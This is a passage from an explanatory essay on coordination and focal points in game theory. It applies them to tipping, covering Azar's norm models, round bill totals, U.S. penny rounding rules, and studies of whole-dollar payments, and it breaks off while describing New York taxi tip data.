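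The theory makes its most distinctive prediction when no single block stands out. Suppose that three of ten blocks are red, which everyone notices, and two of the others have a faint wavy grain, which a partner notices with probability *v*. Two players who both pick a red block match one time in three. Two who both pick a wavy block match half the time, but a partner who hasn't noticed the grain will pick a red one. A player who has noticed the grain therefore has a *v*/2 chance of matching by picking a wavy block, which is better than one in three only if *v* is greater than two-thirds. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, report an experiment that confirmed this trade-off between how small a group is and how likely the partner is to have noticed it, along with most of the theory's other claims.

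Bacharach and Stahl then combined frames with levels of reasoning, which let them drop payoff dominance, the principle that players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Their level-0 player chooses at random among the groups she notices, then at random within the group. If she notices the shapes, she takes the pyramid half the time and each cube one time in 18. If half of level-0 players notice the shapes, 30 percent of all level-0 players take the pyramid and about 8 percent take any given cube. A level-1 player who has noticed the pyramid takes it because it gives her the best chance of a match. The model has to assume that people who aren't thinking strategically are as likely to choose a group of one as a group of nine.

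### Team reasoning

Sugden and Bacharach also developed a theory called *team reasoning*, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of predicting what the other will do and responding to it. She looks for the rule that would be best for both players if both followed it, and then does her part.

Suppose two people each choose 10, 9 or 8, and each wins that many dollars if they match. In ordinary game theory, each player's best choice is whatever number they expect the other to choose, even if that is 9 or 8. A team reasoner chooses 10 because both choosing 10 is the best outcome for the pair.

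Now suppose the options are 10, 10, 10 and 9, with nothing to distinguish the three tens. If both players follow the rule "choose a 10", they pick the same one a third of the time and win $3.33 on average. If both follow the rule "choose the 9", they always win $9. The 9 is now the team's best choice, and most often people chose it when experimenters gave them this problem. The same reasoning applies to choosing among Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Players who both choose "a luxury brand" match one time in three, while players who both choose "the ordinary brand" always match, and people chose Ford most often.

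Gilbert would not accept team reasoning as a solution to her problem. A team reasoner does her part because the result is good if both people do theirs. Gilbert holds that this can't be a reason for one person to act, because one person's action doesn't ensure the other's. If Sally stops to ask whether Joe is reasoning as a team member, her choice again depends on what she expects him to do, and his on what he expects her to do. Team reasoning is therefore more convincing as an account of how people coordinate than as a proof that they are right to do it that way.

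It also leaves open when people think this way. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, suggest that people may see themselves as a group when they win or lose together, as the two players always do in a pure matching game. That would help to explain why a ten-cent difference in payoffs reduced coordination so much in Crawford and colleagues' experiments, though the experiments didn't test this explanation.

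### Putting the theories to the test

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists, 14 in each city, to test cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning. People's picks when they have no reason to match show what level-0 players do, and their guesses about others' picks show what a level-1 player would expect. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, people trying to coordinate should choose the option that people guess others picked. Team reasoners can choose an option that hardly anybody picks or guesses, if a rule singles it out.

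In the Amsterdam experiment, players coordinated on odd ones out such as Mannheim, which strongly supported team reasoning. In the Nottingham experiment, players tended to coordinate on favorites such as Paris, which supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The two experiments used different lists and different people, so it is hard to tell why their results differed. People seem able to reason in either way, and neither theory predicts which way they will use on a new list.

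The 2010 experiments left out another explanation, which is that a player might assume the partner will choose at random. With the options 10, 9 and 8, such a player should choose 10, because each number is equally likely to match and 10 pays the most. Team reasoning also recommends 10, so choices in the usual games don't show which explanation is right.

Bardsley and Ule used a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that many units, worth half a euro each. If they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The pair does best if both choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, a player who picks 10 loses 8 units on average, while one who picks 2 or 3 loses only 5.2.

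Of 44 students in Amsterdam, 28 chose 10 when their partner was free to choose, but only 6 did when a computer drew the partner's number at random. The same students made both choices, so a simple liking for 10 can't explain the difference. In a second experiment with 90 students, Bardsley and Ule kept the numbers from 1 to 10 but changed the prizes, so that the best match was 7, 8 or 5, depending on the version. The students had to work out the best match from a puzzle. In one version, a match on a prime number paid its full value and a match on any other number paid half.

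| Game | Best match for the pair | Chose it | Best reply to a random partner | Chose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 10 | 64% | 2 or 3 | 7% |
| Prime-number puzzle | 7 | 46% | 2 or 3 | 7% |
| Factorial puzzle | 8 | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| Powers puzzle | 5 | 50% | 1 or 2 | 25% |

Few people behaved as if their partner were choosing at random. Many didn't choose the team's best number either, but in the second experiment this may have been because they got the arithmetic wrong. When the students knew that a computer would choose the best number for their partner, they only had to work out the same number, and 44 of the 90 did. With a human partner, 44 chose it too. Some students were also more cautious with a human partner. Of the 35 who changed their number between the two situations, 26 chose a lower one with the human.

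The experiments provide stronger evidence against the random-partner explanation than for team reasoning. A student who merely expected others to go for the biggest joint prize would also have chosen 10. The prizes also showed which number was best, whereas nothing in the payoffs distinguishes heads, Grand Central Station or a $50.00 total from the alternatives. Bardsley and Ule conclude that two explanations remain consistent with the evidence, team reasoning and the psychological pull of some options.

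When two people try to name the same side of a coin, a rule to name heads works exactly as well as a rule to name tails, because each is the only option of its kind. Neither team reasoning nor the random-partner explanation can separate them, yet most of Schelling's respondents named heads. Heads must have come to mind first, so both explanations also need an account of what comes to mind.

*Salience as an emergent property* (Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui, 2012) offers a model of how people could come to favor options that stand out. When people in the model face a new problem, they choose an action that resembles what worked in similar problems before. If they recognize some similarities more reliably than others, conventions tend to form around those. The model would fit Schelling's road trip, where collecting mail led all three friends to think of the post office.

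## Is leaving a tip a coordination problem?

A focal point helps people who gain by matching one another. The diner with the $42.30 bill gains nothing if somebody else also leaves $7.70, so it is not obvious whom the diner could be trying to match. The candidates are the server, the other customers, a friend sharing the bill, and a cashier waiting for the money.

### Who is matching whom?

A diner usually wants to leave about what the server expects, say $8. Only the diner gains from an accurate guess, since a much smaller tip would be embarrassing and a much larger one would cost more than necessary. The server would rather have $12 than $8. The diner is therefore guessing rather than coordinating, as the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments use those terms.

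In an online discussion, *Should Rationalists Tip at Restaurants?*, one participant argues that a customer who tips is cooperating with the waiter and with past and future customers, because everyone's tips affect the service that everyone gets. That describes a cooperation problem rather than a coordination game. In a coordination game, knowing that others tip would be reason enough to tip, but a traveler who will never return saves money by leaving nothing, whether or not other customers tip.

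Other customers' tipping can provide that kind of reason if people dislike standing out. *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding* (2021), which follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, gives the example of someone who tips at home but not in a country where few customers tip and nobody expects it. She is presumably just as grateful for good service there, but her expectations are different. Coffee shop workers also rely on expectations when they put their own money in the tip jar so that the next customer will think others have tipped. Customers match each other only loosely, though, because they just want to be somewhere near the others and rarely see what anyone else left.

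Friends who split a bill without discussing it have a much clearer coordination problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each slip cash into the folder for a $42.30 bill, and both want the tip to be between 15 and 20 percent. If each puts in $25, the total is $50.00. If Ann puts in $25 and Ben puts in only half the bill, $21.15, the tip is $3.85, or about 9 percent, and one of them has to raise the subject. How much Ben should put in depends on what Ann puts in, and many pairs of payments work, including $30 and $20. Each would rather pay the $20, so their interests also conflict, as in Schelling's tax-sharing game.

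A total of $50.00 would help Ann and Ben if both thought of it, because it fixes the tip and splits into two round shares. It would help three friends less, since each would owe $16.67. If they all paid the same number of whole dollars, the closest totals would be $48, which makes the tip too small, and $51, which makes it slightly more than 20 percent.

In the last case, a customer hands a cashier a $50 note for the $42.30 bill and says nothing. The cashier can count out the change or put it in the tip jar, and the customer can wait or walk away.

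| | Cashier counts out the change | Cashier puts it in the tip jar |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer waits** | The customer gets $7.70 back | The customer has to ask for the money |
| **Customer walks away** | The cashier is left holding $7.70 | The cashier's tip is $7.70 |

If the customer is willing to tip about $7.70, two of the four outcomes work and the other two are awkward. Schelling has a similar example, in which two people are cut off during a telephone call and both get a busy signal if both call back. The cashier can guess from the $50 note that the change may be a tip, because $7.70 is normal for this bill. Three $20 notes would leave $17.70, which the cashier would be unlikely to take for a tip. But the customer can simply say "keep the change", and people who can talk have little need for a focal point.

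### The cost of straying from the expected tip

Most tips involve neither a silent friend nor a silent cashier, so the case that matters most is the diner who cares about what other people regard as normal. The economist Ofer Azar (2003), in *What sustains social norms and how they evolve?*, modeled such a person. In a simplified version, the diner pays a tip of g dollars and believes that the expected tip is n dollars. Straying from n causes discomfort, which the model measures in dollars as a(g − n)². The number a is larger for people who mind more. The total cost of a tip is

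g + a(g − n)²

Suppose a is 0.4 and the expected tip is $8. Leaving a tip $1 away from that feels as bad as losing 40 cents, and leaving one $2 away feels as bad as losing $1.60.

| Tip | Discomfort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| $7.70 | $0.04 | $7.74 |
| $6.75 | $0.63 | $7.38 |
| $6.00 | $1.60 | $7.60 |
| $5.00 | $3.60 | $8.60 |

The best tip is the one at which another cent would cost exactly as much as the discomfort it removes. Below the expected tip, each extra dollar reduces discomfort at a rate of 2a(n − g). Setting this equal to 1, the price of a dollar, gives

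g = n − 1/(2a)

With these numbers, the best tip is 8 − 1/0.8, or $6.75.

If the diner learned that people expected $9 instead of $8, the best tip would also rise by a dollar, to $7.75. In this respect the diner behaves like a player in a coordination game, but the best tip is always $1.25 below the expected one. The diner doesn't match the expected tip because small shortfalls cause so little discomfort. Leaving $7.99 instead of $8.00 saves a cent and causes discomfort worth less than a hundredth of a cent.

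In Azar's model, the expected tip in each period is the average tip of the period before. If everyone is like this diner, an expected tip of $8.00 produces tips of $6.75. People then expect $6.75 and leave $5.50, and the amounts continue to fall to $4.25, $3.00, $1.75, $0.50 and finally nothing. Azar proved that the same thing happens with any discomfort that grows smoothly from zero, so it doesn't depend on the square in the formula. (Rounding could interrupt the decline, because a person who tips in whole dollars can't shave off a few cents.)

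In the model, tipping is not a coordination game. If it were, everyone leaving $8 would be a Nash equilibrium, and so would everyone leaving $7 or $9. But each diner would do better by leaving a little less than the rest, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to tip.

### Does missing by a cent hurt?

A small change in the assumptions turns the model back into a coordination game. In the example, the diner saves at most 62.5 cents, net of discomfort, by tipping below $8. Suppose that falling even a cent short caused extra shame worth more than that. The diner would then leave exactly $8, or exactly $7 or $9 if people expected those amounts. In an older model by the economist George Akerlof, a person either obeys a custom or breaks it, and costly customs can survive.

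Azar argued that small deviations from the tipping norm don't bother people. He wrote that norms among workers are not "such a clear focal point" that the tiniest departure would hurt, and he made the same argument about restaurants. Americans say the norm is 15 percent, but they may not know whether to apply it before or after tax, whether to round to a nickel, a quarter or a dollar, or how much to take off for a friendly waiter who couldn't answer questions about the menu. If the average tip on a $40.65 bill is $6.77, nobody is likely to feel guilty about leaving two cents less.

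He also had 1991 survey data on 597 customers of six Minnesota restaurants. Only 24, or 4 percent, had tipped between 14.9 and 15.1 percent of the bill. Another 25 had tipped within 0.1 percentage points of the group's average, 13.72 percent. If people felt a jolt at missing either figure, far more should have hit it.

The test is weaker evidence against focal points than it looks. On a $42.30 bill, a tip within that narrow band around 15 percent would have to be between $6.31 and $6.38. No tip in that range is a whole number of dollars or brings the total to one, so a diner who aimed at 15 percent and then rounded would count as having missed. The data rule out an exact percentage as the amount everyone tries to hit, but some diners could still have been aiming at a round amount.

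The decision to tip at all is closer to Akerlof's model. Leaving nothing breaks the custom more clearly than leaving $7.69 does, so a diner may feel uncomfortable only at zero. That discomfort would sustain tipping without determining how much people leave.

### Why tips did not wear away

Tips in the United States have risen. Azar found that etiquette books and other sources put the usual restaurant tip at 10 percent in both 1895 and 1928. Fifteen percent was standard by 1984, and a 1997 guide reported that the figure for excellent service in elegant restaurants was moving toward 20 percent. The recommended tip for taxi drivers rose from 10 percent to about 20 percent over the same century. These books describe what people ought to leave, and the Minnesota diners averaged somewhat less than the standard 15 percent. Even so, if everybody were quietly tipping below the norm, it would be hard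 to explain why the recommended tip rose over a century. Stevens (2026), in *Americans hate tipping. So why haven't they stopped?*, reports that restaurant gratuities are holding steady despite a loud backlash.

Azar concluded that at least some people must gain something from tipping besides avoiding disapproval. In the simplified model, suppose that a generous diner gets h dollars' worth of satisfaction from each dollar of the tip. The best tip becomes

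g = n + (h − 1)/(2a)

When people expect an $8 tip, a diner who gets $2 of satisfaction per dollar tipped leaves $9.25, and one who cares only about conforming leaves $6.75. If diners are split evenly between these two types, the average tip is $8.00 and the norm holds. The outcome is very sensitive to that split.

| Share of generous diners | What happens to an expected tip of $8 |
|---|---|
| 40% | It falls by 25 cents a period at first and settles at about 83 cents, when the other diners leave nothing |
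| 50% | It stays at $8, and would stay at $7 or $9 too |
| 60% | It rises by 25 cents a period without limit |

A norm that everyone follows lasts only if there is an exact balance, and only then could many different norms last. Azar chose simple formulas to show that tips can rise, as they do in practice. The formulas don't explain why tips would settle at a particular level.

Debo and Snitkovsky (2025), in *A Modeling Framework for Tipping in the Presence of a Social Norm*, avoid this instability by limiting generosity. In their model, customers like to share with the server the benefit they got from the meal, which is what it was worth to them minus its price. Without social pressure, a customer would give the server half of this benefit. Someone who would have paid $60 for the $42.30 meal got $17.70 of benefit and would tip $8.85 out of appreciation. Someone who would have paid only $50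 would tip $3.85, but feels pressure to leave more. If the smallest tip that satisfies this pressure is $6.75, the first customer still leaves $8.85 and the second raises the tip to $6.75.

As in Azar's model, people who tip to conform give less than the customary amount. Since the customary amount is the average, some customers must give more than that, out of appreciation. Debo and Snitkovsky prove that, under their assumptions about how much customers value the service, the custom can settle at only one level. If nobody tips at first, the average rises until it reaches that level. If they are right, the size of the customary tip isn't an arbitrary choice among equally workable conventions, unlike the choice between driving on the left or the right. Differences between countries would have to come from differences in social pressure or in how much people value the service.

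### What people gain by tipping

Azar (2009), in *Tipping Motivations and Behavior in the US and Israel*, asked 359 people, most of them students, to mark every reason they tipped. The Americans most often marked the social norm, followed by gratitude and the knowledge that waiters depend on tips. The Israelis most often marked gratitude. Few in either country said they tipped to get better service next time or to avoid being yelled at.

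Azar counted following the norm, gratitude and the waiter's income as positive reasons, and guilt, embarrassment, bad service in the future and being yelled at as negative ones. On average, 73 percent of the Americans marked each positive reason and 31 percent marked each negative one. In Israel, the figures were 53 and 10 percent. These results support his earlier argument less than they seem to, because he counts following the norm as a positive reason here, whereas in the model people follow it to avoid discomfort.

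People may also be poor judges of their own motives. The same respondents said they would tip much more for excellent service than for poor service, but actual tips vary much less. *Frictionless Gratitude* (AlKhazraji and Tolpa, 2026) cites an analysis by Michael Lynn and Michael McCall of 13 studies, covering 2,547 dining parties, which found that better service goes with larger tips, but that the link is much weaker than people generally suppose. Tufts Now (2024) reports that service quality accounted for only about a 2 percent variation in the amount left.

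However, gratitude doesn't have to depend on the quality of the food or the speed of the service. Dolan (2026), in *Do small gestures on a restaurant check boost tips in Turkey*, describes three field experiments in Istanbul that tested gestures such as writing "thank you" or drawing a smiley on the check. The gestures raised tips, as they do in the United States, but Turkish tips were still far smaller overall. A friendly gesture can raise a tip above the customary level, but that level seems to affect the tip more than the gesture does.

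People may also tip to look generous, which requires an audience. In AlKhazraji and Tolpa's extension of Azar's model, making a tip less visible weakens the pressure to conform and the wish to impress, but not the fairness motive, which people can feel when nobody is watching. They point to a nationwide experiment with Uber, in which many riders still tipped through the app, out of the driver's sight. In Azar's survey, it made no systematic difference whether respondents imagined eating alone or with a friend. Neither result fits well with the idea that people tip mainly to impress those around them, though the survey concerned imagined meals.

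In *The Psychic and Cognitive Costs of Tipping*, Donkor (2019) tried to measure the discomfort of tipping below the norm, using New York taxi rides paid for by card. He estimated that passengers regarded 20 percent as the norm and that leaving five points less caused guilt worth about 42 cents. Those five points come to 61 cents on the average fare of $12.17, so a passenger who cared only about money and guilt would come out 19 cents ahead by leaving 15 percent. The average tip was about 19 percent, so something besides guilt was keeping tips high. Generosity may have been part of the reason. The payment screen was another part, because Donkor also found that passengers would rather accept a suggested percentage than work out their own. His sample also excluded rides without a recorded tip, which makes the average look higher.

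### A game in which the server does not move

Even if people care about the expected tip, a critic can object that nobody is playing a matching game. When the diner signs the receipt, the server has no choice left to make, and the server's earlier effort wasn't a response to this particular tip. Cowen (2026), in *The economics of tips*, quotes the economists Dylan Balla-Elliott and Isaac Norwich, who linked sales and payroll records at 20,000 American firms. They found that tips are a nearly constant share of revenue and that tipped workers earn more by serving more customers. A server therefore has a reason to be quick with every table, but not to guess what one diner will leave.

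Schelling's general discussion of etiquette, in his chapter on interdependent decisions, offers a way to answer this. He suggests that many rules of etiquette last because they have become solutions to a coordination game. Everyone expects everyone else to expect the rules to be observed, so anyone who breaks one suffers "the pain of conspicuousness". His examples include the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, which people still follow after it has lost whatever authority it had.

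He describes how such expectations outlive the people who hold them. An army unit or a college fraternity can keep its character as its members come and go, because newcomers learn what everyone expects and then help teach it to those who arrive later. Tipping can work the same way. Earlier customers taught the server what to expect, and today's diner helps shape what the server will expect from tomorrow's diners. The diners are the players, and the server's expectation connects them, so one diner's best tip can depend on what the others leave even if the server makes no choices.

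This reply shows that tipping has an element of coordination, but not that choosing the exact amount does. Anyone can hear when a sentence breaks the rule against ending with a preposition, but any tip between 15 and 20 percent follows the tipping rule. In a note to the same passage, Schelling mentions the person who tries to blend into a crowd to avoid a bully or an unwanted job. A diner who wants to blend in can leave any amount in that range, so this motive gives no reason to prefer $7.70 to $7.64. Ann and Ben, with $25 each in hand, do have a reason to care about the exact total, and so does the cashier holding the $50 note.

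## Why would a round total stand out among possible tips?

Ann and Ben each put cash in the folder without talking, so they will reach a total of $50.00 only if both think of it. How likely that is depends first on how many round totals fall within the acceptable range. Some bills have one, and others have several or none.

### One bill, step by step

On the $42.30 bill, a tip of 15 to 20 percent brings the total to between $48.65 and $50.76, which allows 212 possible totals. If two people trying to leave the same total each choose at random among multiples of some amount, such as a dime or a dollar, they match more often when that amount is larger because there are fewer totals to choose from.

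| Totals that both people consider | Number in the range | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Any whole number of cents | 212 | 0.5% |
| Multiples of 5 cents | 43 | 2.3% |
| Multiples of 25 cents | 9 | 11% |
| Multiples of 50 cents | 4 | 25% |
| Whole dollars | 2 ($49 and $50) | 50% |
| Multiples of $5 | 1 ($50) | 100% |

The tip in the last row is $7.70, or 18.2 percent, which hardly anybody would reach by working out a percentage. A diner gets there by choosing a $50 total and subtracting the bill.

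In the table, both people count in the same step. If Ann thinks in fives and Ben in whole dollars, she leaves $50.00 and he leaves either $49.00 or $50.00, so they match half the time. She can't do better, because $49.00 would match Ben just as often but would never match a partner who thinks in fives. Likewise, in variable frame theory, the player who takes the pyramid loses nothing if her partner hasn't noticed the shapes.

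On larger bills, the range of acceptable totals can include more than one multiple of five. For a $130 bill, the range is $149.50 to $156, which includes both $150 and $155, but only $150 is a multiple of ten. People who look for the *roundest* total in the range would therefore agree on $150 without first settling whether to round to fives or tens. On the $42.30 bill, the same rule gives $50.00.

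### Bills with no obvious total

Now suppose the bill is $52.40. The acceptable totals run from $60.26 to $62.88, which include $61 and $62 but no multiple of five. Two people who guess between those two whole-dollar totals match only half the time. Thinking harder may not help them, because $61 is the first whole-dollar total in the range, while $62 is even and slightly nearer the middle. A diner could leave $60, but that makes the tip 14.5 percent, and the partner would have to guess that the diner cares more about a round total than about the usual minimum.

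The range of acceptable totals spans 5 percent of the bill, and multiples of five are $5 apart, so for a bill under $100 the chance that the range contains one is roughly the bill divided by $100. Of the possible bills from $40.00 to $59.99, exactly half allow a total that is a multiple of five. From $20.00 to $29.99, only 28 percent do. Rounding to a multiple of five would therefore lead two people to the same total for some dinner bills, but rarely for coffee.

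The range of plausible totals depends on what people regard as a normal tip. If the usual tip were 10 to 15 percent, the $42.30 bill would allow totals of $47 and $48, and $50 would look lavish. A small disagreement about the norm can hinder coordination more than a tie between two totals. Suppose Ben thinks 15 to 18 percent is normal and Ann thinks 18 to 20 percent is. For Ben, $49 is the only whole-dollar total in the range, because an 18 percent tip brings the total to $49.91. For Ann, $50 is the only one. They end up a dollar apart even though each sees a single obvious answer.

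### A round total against a round tip

A diner can also make something other than the total round. On the $42.30 bill, the main alternatives are these.

| What the diner does | Tip | Total | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds the total to a multiple of $5 | $7.70 | $50.00 | 18.2% |
| Rounds the tip to a whole dollar | $7.00 or $8.00 | $49.30 or $50.30 | 16.5% or 18.9% |
| Leaves exactly 20 percent | $8.46 | $50.76 | 20.0% |
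| Accepts a suggested 18 percent | $7.61 | $49.91 | 18.0% |

On the $42.30 bill, the round tips are $7.00 and $8.00. The $8.00 tip stands out more because it is 20 percent of $40, which a diner gets by dropping the odd $2.30 before calculating. This makes it a serious alternative to the round total, and on other bills the round tip clearly stands out more. On the $52.40 bill, $10.00 is the only acceptable tip that is a multiple of five, and no acceptable total is. On the $42.30 bill, $50.00 is the only acceptable total that is a multiple of five, and no acceptable tip is.

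Twenty percent is a round number too, and Donkor's estimates suggest that New York taxi passengers regard it as the norm. But people don't all apply it to the same amount. If the $42.30 bill includes 8 percent sales tax, the food cost $39.17, and 20 percent of that is $7.83 rather than $8.46. Two diners who both aim for 20 percent can therefore leave tips that differ by 63 cents. A total of $50.00 is the same whether or not the diner tips on the tax.

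The suggested amount has a different advantage, because somebody has pointed to it. In one of Schelling's puzzles, one man has lost $16 and another has found it. They must agree on a reward or lose all the money, and each has to write down his claim without further discussion. Before they do, a mediator tells each of them that two-thirds for the owner and one-third for the finder would be reasonable, "perhaps rounded off to $11 and $5". All 15 people who answered the puzzle went along with the $5 reward. A tip menu can work like the mediator if both people see it, though a menu with 15, 18 and 20 percent on it gives them three suggestions instead of one.

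If two diners each noticed the $50.00 total, the $8.00 tip, the 20 percent tip and the suggested 18 percent, and had no reason to prefer any of them, they would choose the same one a quarter of the time. They would do better if only whole-dollar totals came to mind, much as Gneezy and Rottenstreich's players did better when the presidents on the cards were obscure.

A round total, a round tip and a round percentage occasionally give the same amount. On a $50.00 bill, for example, a 20 percent tip is $10.00 and brings the total to $60.00.

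### Why the total might win

When a diner pays in cash, the total is the amount that changes hands. On a paper card slip, the diner writes the total on the bottom line, where the server reads it. The tip has its own line, but $7.70 looks arbitrary without the $50.00 total beneath it. The total is even more prominent for Ann and Ben, because the folder holds a single pile of money with no separate tip.

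Other ways of paying draw attention to the tip rather than the total. If a diner pays a $42.30 bill by card and leaves $8 in cash, the total of $50.30 appears nowhere. A payment screen that shows percentages draws attention to the percentages. So a round total is most likely to stand out when people pay for the meal and the service together, in a form that everyone involved can see.

Round numbers also come to mind easily. *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity* (2022) collects findings that people process and remember them with less effort than other numbers, and use them far more often in speech and writing. One group of researchers found that people pay off moderate debts sooner when the amount ends in 0 or 5, and attributed this to the same ease. This ease helps people coordinate because it is so widespread. Ann can be confident that Ben finds $50.00 easier to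 think of than $49.87 without knowing his tastes. But this doesn't favor a round total over a round tip, because $8.00 is easy to think of too.

### The salesman's $7.63

Schelling wrote about round numbers mainly when discussing open bargaining, where the two sides can talk. He saw "a strong magnetism in mathematical simplicity" in the numbers that bargainers settle on. His example is a car salesman who works out a "rock-bottom" price of $2,507.63 in front of the customer. Schelling thought such a salesman was "fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63."

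The $7.63 is only 0.3 percent of the price, so the salesman can afford to give it up. But the customer could also ask for $2,505 or $2,480, and the salesman could refuse any of these prices. They are likely to stop at $2,500 because each can see that the other will regard it as a stopping place. Schelling himself calls this example trivial. He was more impressed by the contributions to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which aided countries after the Second World War. The formula chosen from a great variety of proposals was 1 percent of each country's national product, which he called "the roundest conceivable number." The United States also preferred this formula, which may have helped it win.

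Schelling explained the pull of round numbers with a general point about concessions. In most bargaining, each side would accept somewhat less rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other. A bargainer could therefore be pushed off any position, and he needs some reason to hold it. Someone who has been demanding 60 percent and falls back to 50 can dig in there. If he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep sliding. His reason for stopping at 50 may be weak, but he can at least defend it by asking, "If not here, where?"

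If Ann and Ben did talk, a round total would be easier to justify. If Ben suggested $49.50, Ann could ask why not $49.25, and he would have no good answer. If he suggested $50.00, he could say that it is a round number. A diner alone at a table has no one to bargain with, so this applies less directly, but it may still matter to someone who wants to tip a little less without seeming mean. Lowering the total from $50.00 to $49.99 saves a cent and looks deliberate, while the next round total down, $49.00, gives the server a whole dollar less.

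Schelling's evidence here is weaker than his evidence for coordination without talking. The car and the relief fund are observations that don't compare round amounts with uneven ones. In the $16 puzzle, the mediator named the rounded figures aloud, and the players might have accepted $10.67 and $5.33 just as readily. Schelling argues that the same mental process is probably at work in both settings, since people converge on conspicuous answers when they can't talk, and bargainers who can talk often end up at conspicuous answers too. This is plausible, but buyers and sellers might also settle on $2,500 because it is easier to write, count and remember.

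### Round by whose count?

Which numbers count as round depends on how people count and, for money, partly on the coins and notes in use. In the United States, the Mint struck the last penny for circulation on November 12, 2025, and President Trump signed the Common Cents Act, which ends production permanently, on November 20, 2026. Lair (2026) explains in *America Just Retired the Penny by Law* that the roughly 114 billion existing pennies remain legal tender and that only cash totals change, because card, check and electronic payments still settle to the exact cent.

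Daily Voice's *Penny's Formal End Nears As Congress Passes Bill Updating Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that a business that can't give exact change may round amounts ending in 1, 2, 6 or 7 cents down to the nearest nickel, and amounts ending in 3, 4, 8 or 9 cents up. For example, a purchase that comes to $10.02 after tax becomes $10.00, and one that comes to $10.04 becomes $10.05 (CBS News, *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law*). Before the law, customers could sue a business that failed to give exact change, even if it had rounded in their favor.

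The *Common Cents Act* (2026), as the U.S. Senate passed it in August, makes rounding optional and lets a business apply the rounding rule to either the total with tax or the change it owes. If a customer pays a $42.33 bill with a $50 note, the cashier can round the bill up to $42.35 or the change down from $7.67 to $7.65, and the customer gets $7.65 either way. The published rule now settles the last few cents, which people would otherwise need a focal point to agree on.

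A diner who pays the $42.30 bill in cash without pennies can choose from only 43 of the 212 acceptable totals, while a diner with a card can choose from all 212. In New Zealand, which dropped its 5-cent coin in 2006 according to Lair, the same bill and range would leave 21 cash totals. The number of possible cash totals may fall further in the United States too, since the new law sets out a procedure for discontinuing other coins. Gunn (2026) reports in *After the penny, Congress looks to tackle the cost of the nickel* that some lawmakers want to deal with the nickel next, though they aim to make it cheaper to produce.

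$49 and $50 stay on the list through all these changes, but the roundness of smaller amounts changes. When pennies were plentiful, one in five possible totals ended in 0 or 5 cents. Once people stop carrying pennies, every cash total does, so that ending no longer makes a total stand out.

A total that just misses a round number can also stand out. *0.001% and Counting* (Sayag, Snir and Levy, 2025) quotes a *New York Times* column about a tall coffee that Starbucks priced at $2.01, tax included, in Manhattan in 2012. One customer didn't much mind the ten-cent increase but was furious about the extra penny. Another put down two $1 bills and found they weren't enough. They objected to having to find a penny, which is a reason to want a round total even with nobody to coordinate with.

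Custom as well as coinage affects which price endings are common, as Sayag and colleagues found in Israel. The country abolished its 0.01-shekel coin in 1991 and its 0.05-shekel coin in 2008, after which shops rounded cash totals to the nearest 0.10 shekel and nobody could pay exactly 9.99 shekels in cash. Yet in 2013, 61 percent of prices in supermarkets and drugstores still ended in 9, and only 18 percent ended in 0. In small grocery stores, which used the same coins but had different pricing customs, 76 percent ended in 0 and 19 percent in 9. The difference lasted until January 2014, when a new regulation required nearly all prices to end in 0.

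Banknotes can also make a round total stand out. An American can pay $50.00 with one note, while $49.00 takes at least seven without $2 bills. Shared culture can make a number without zeros prominent too. The answers Schelling received included $64, a figure from a quiz show, but that number stands out only to a partner who knows the program.

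## Do people round their totals when they tip?

Some do, but whole-dollar tips are much more common than round totals. In *Do consumers prefer round prices?*, Lynn, Flynn and Helion (2013) examined more than 9,000 credit card receipts from a restaurant in Poughkeepsie, New York. According to strategy+business' *The Psychology of Pricing*, about 73 percent of the diners tipped a whole number of dollars and another 8 percent tipped to the half dollar. If diners had no preference among cent amounts, about 1 percent of tips would be whole dollars.

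A diner whose bill has odd cents can round either the tip or the total, but not both. Nearly a quarter of the diners with such bills left an uneven tip that brought the total to a round number. On a $42.30 bill, working out the $7.70 tip that makes $50 takes more effort than writing down $8. Lynn and colleagues took diners' willingness to do the extra arithmetic as a sign of how strongly people prefer round amounts.

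These percentages are hard to reconcile, however. If 81 percent of diners rounded the tip to a dollar or half dollar, that leaves only 19 percent, less than the "nearly a quarter" said to have rounded the total. Both figures can be right if roughly a fifth of the bills already came to a whole dollar, which seems unlikely once a restaurant adds sales tax. The quarter may instead be a share of the diners who left an uneven tip, in which case only about one diner in 15 rounded the total. On either reading, round tips outnumbered round totals by at least about three to one.

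### A video game and a gas pump

The other two situations involved no tip. The makers of the video game *World of Goo* celebrated its first anniversary by letting people pay what they wanted for it through PayPal. More than 65,000 buyers in 104 countries paid between a cent and $150 each. At a convenience store in upstate New York, drivers pumped their own gas, so they controlled the total at which they stopped.

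| What people chose | Number of payments | Whole dollars | Half dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant tip | More than 9,000 | 73% | 8% |
| Price of the game | More than 65,000 | 57% | 4% |
| Gas purchase | 1,301 | 56% | 4% |

Another 7 percent of the gas purchases ended in exactly one cent, presumably because drivers aimed at a whole dollar and let go of the handle too late. Fewer than 1 percent came to a whole number of gallons, so drivers were rounding the price, not the quantity.

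Each practical reason for choosing whole dollars explains only some of these results. Drivers who pay cash may want to avoid small change, and those who hand over $20 before pumping will end on a whole dollar without trying. Neither reason applies to people paying through PayPal, for whom typing 5 is quicker than typing 5.37. But stopping a pump at exactly $40.00 takes more care than stopping it anywhere else. Lynn and colleagues concluded that people simply like round prices. A driver at a pump has nobody to match, so a large share of round amounts on restaurant receipts doesn't show that diners are trying to match anyone.

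### Whole-dollar suggestions in New York taxis

Receipts show which amounts people choose, but not whether roundness affected their choice. Cross and Zhang (2022), in *Paying for Integers*, tested this with records of 44 million New York taxi rides paid for by card between February and August 2012. At the end of each ride, a screen suggested tips of 20, 25 and 30 percent, and passengers could enter any other amount on a number pad. More than half chose one of the suggestions.

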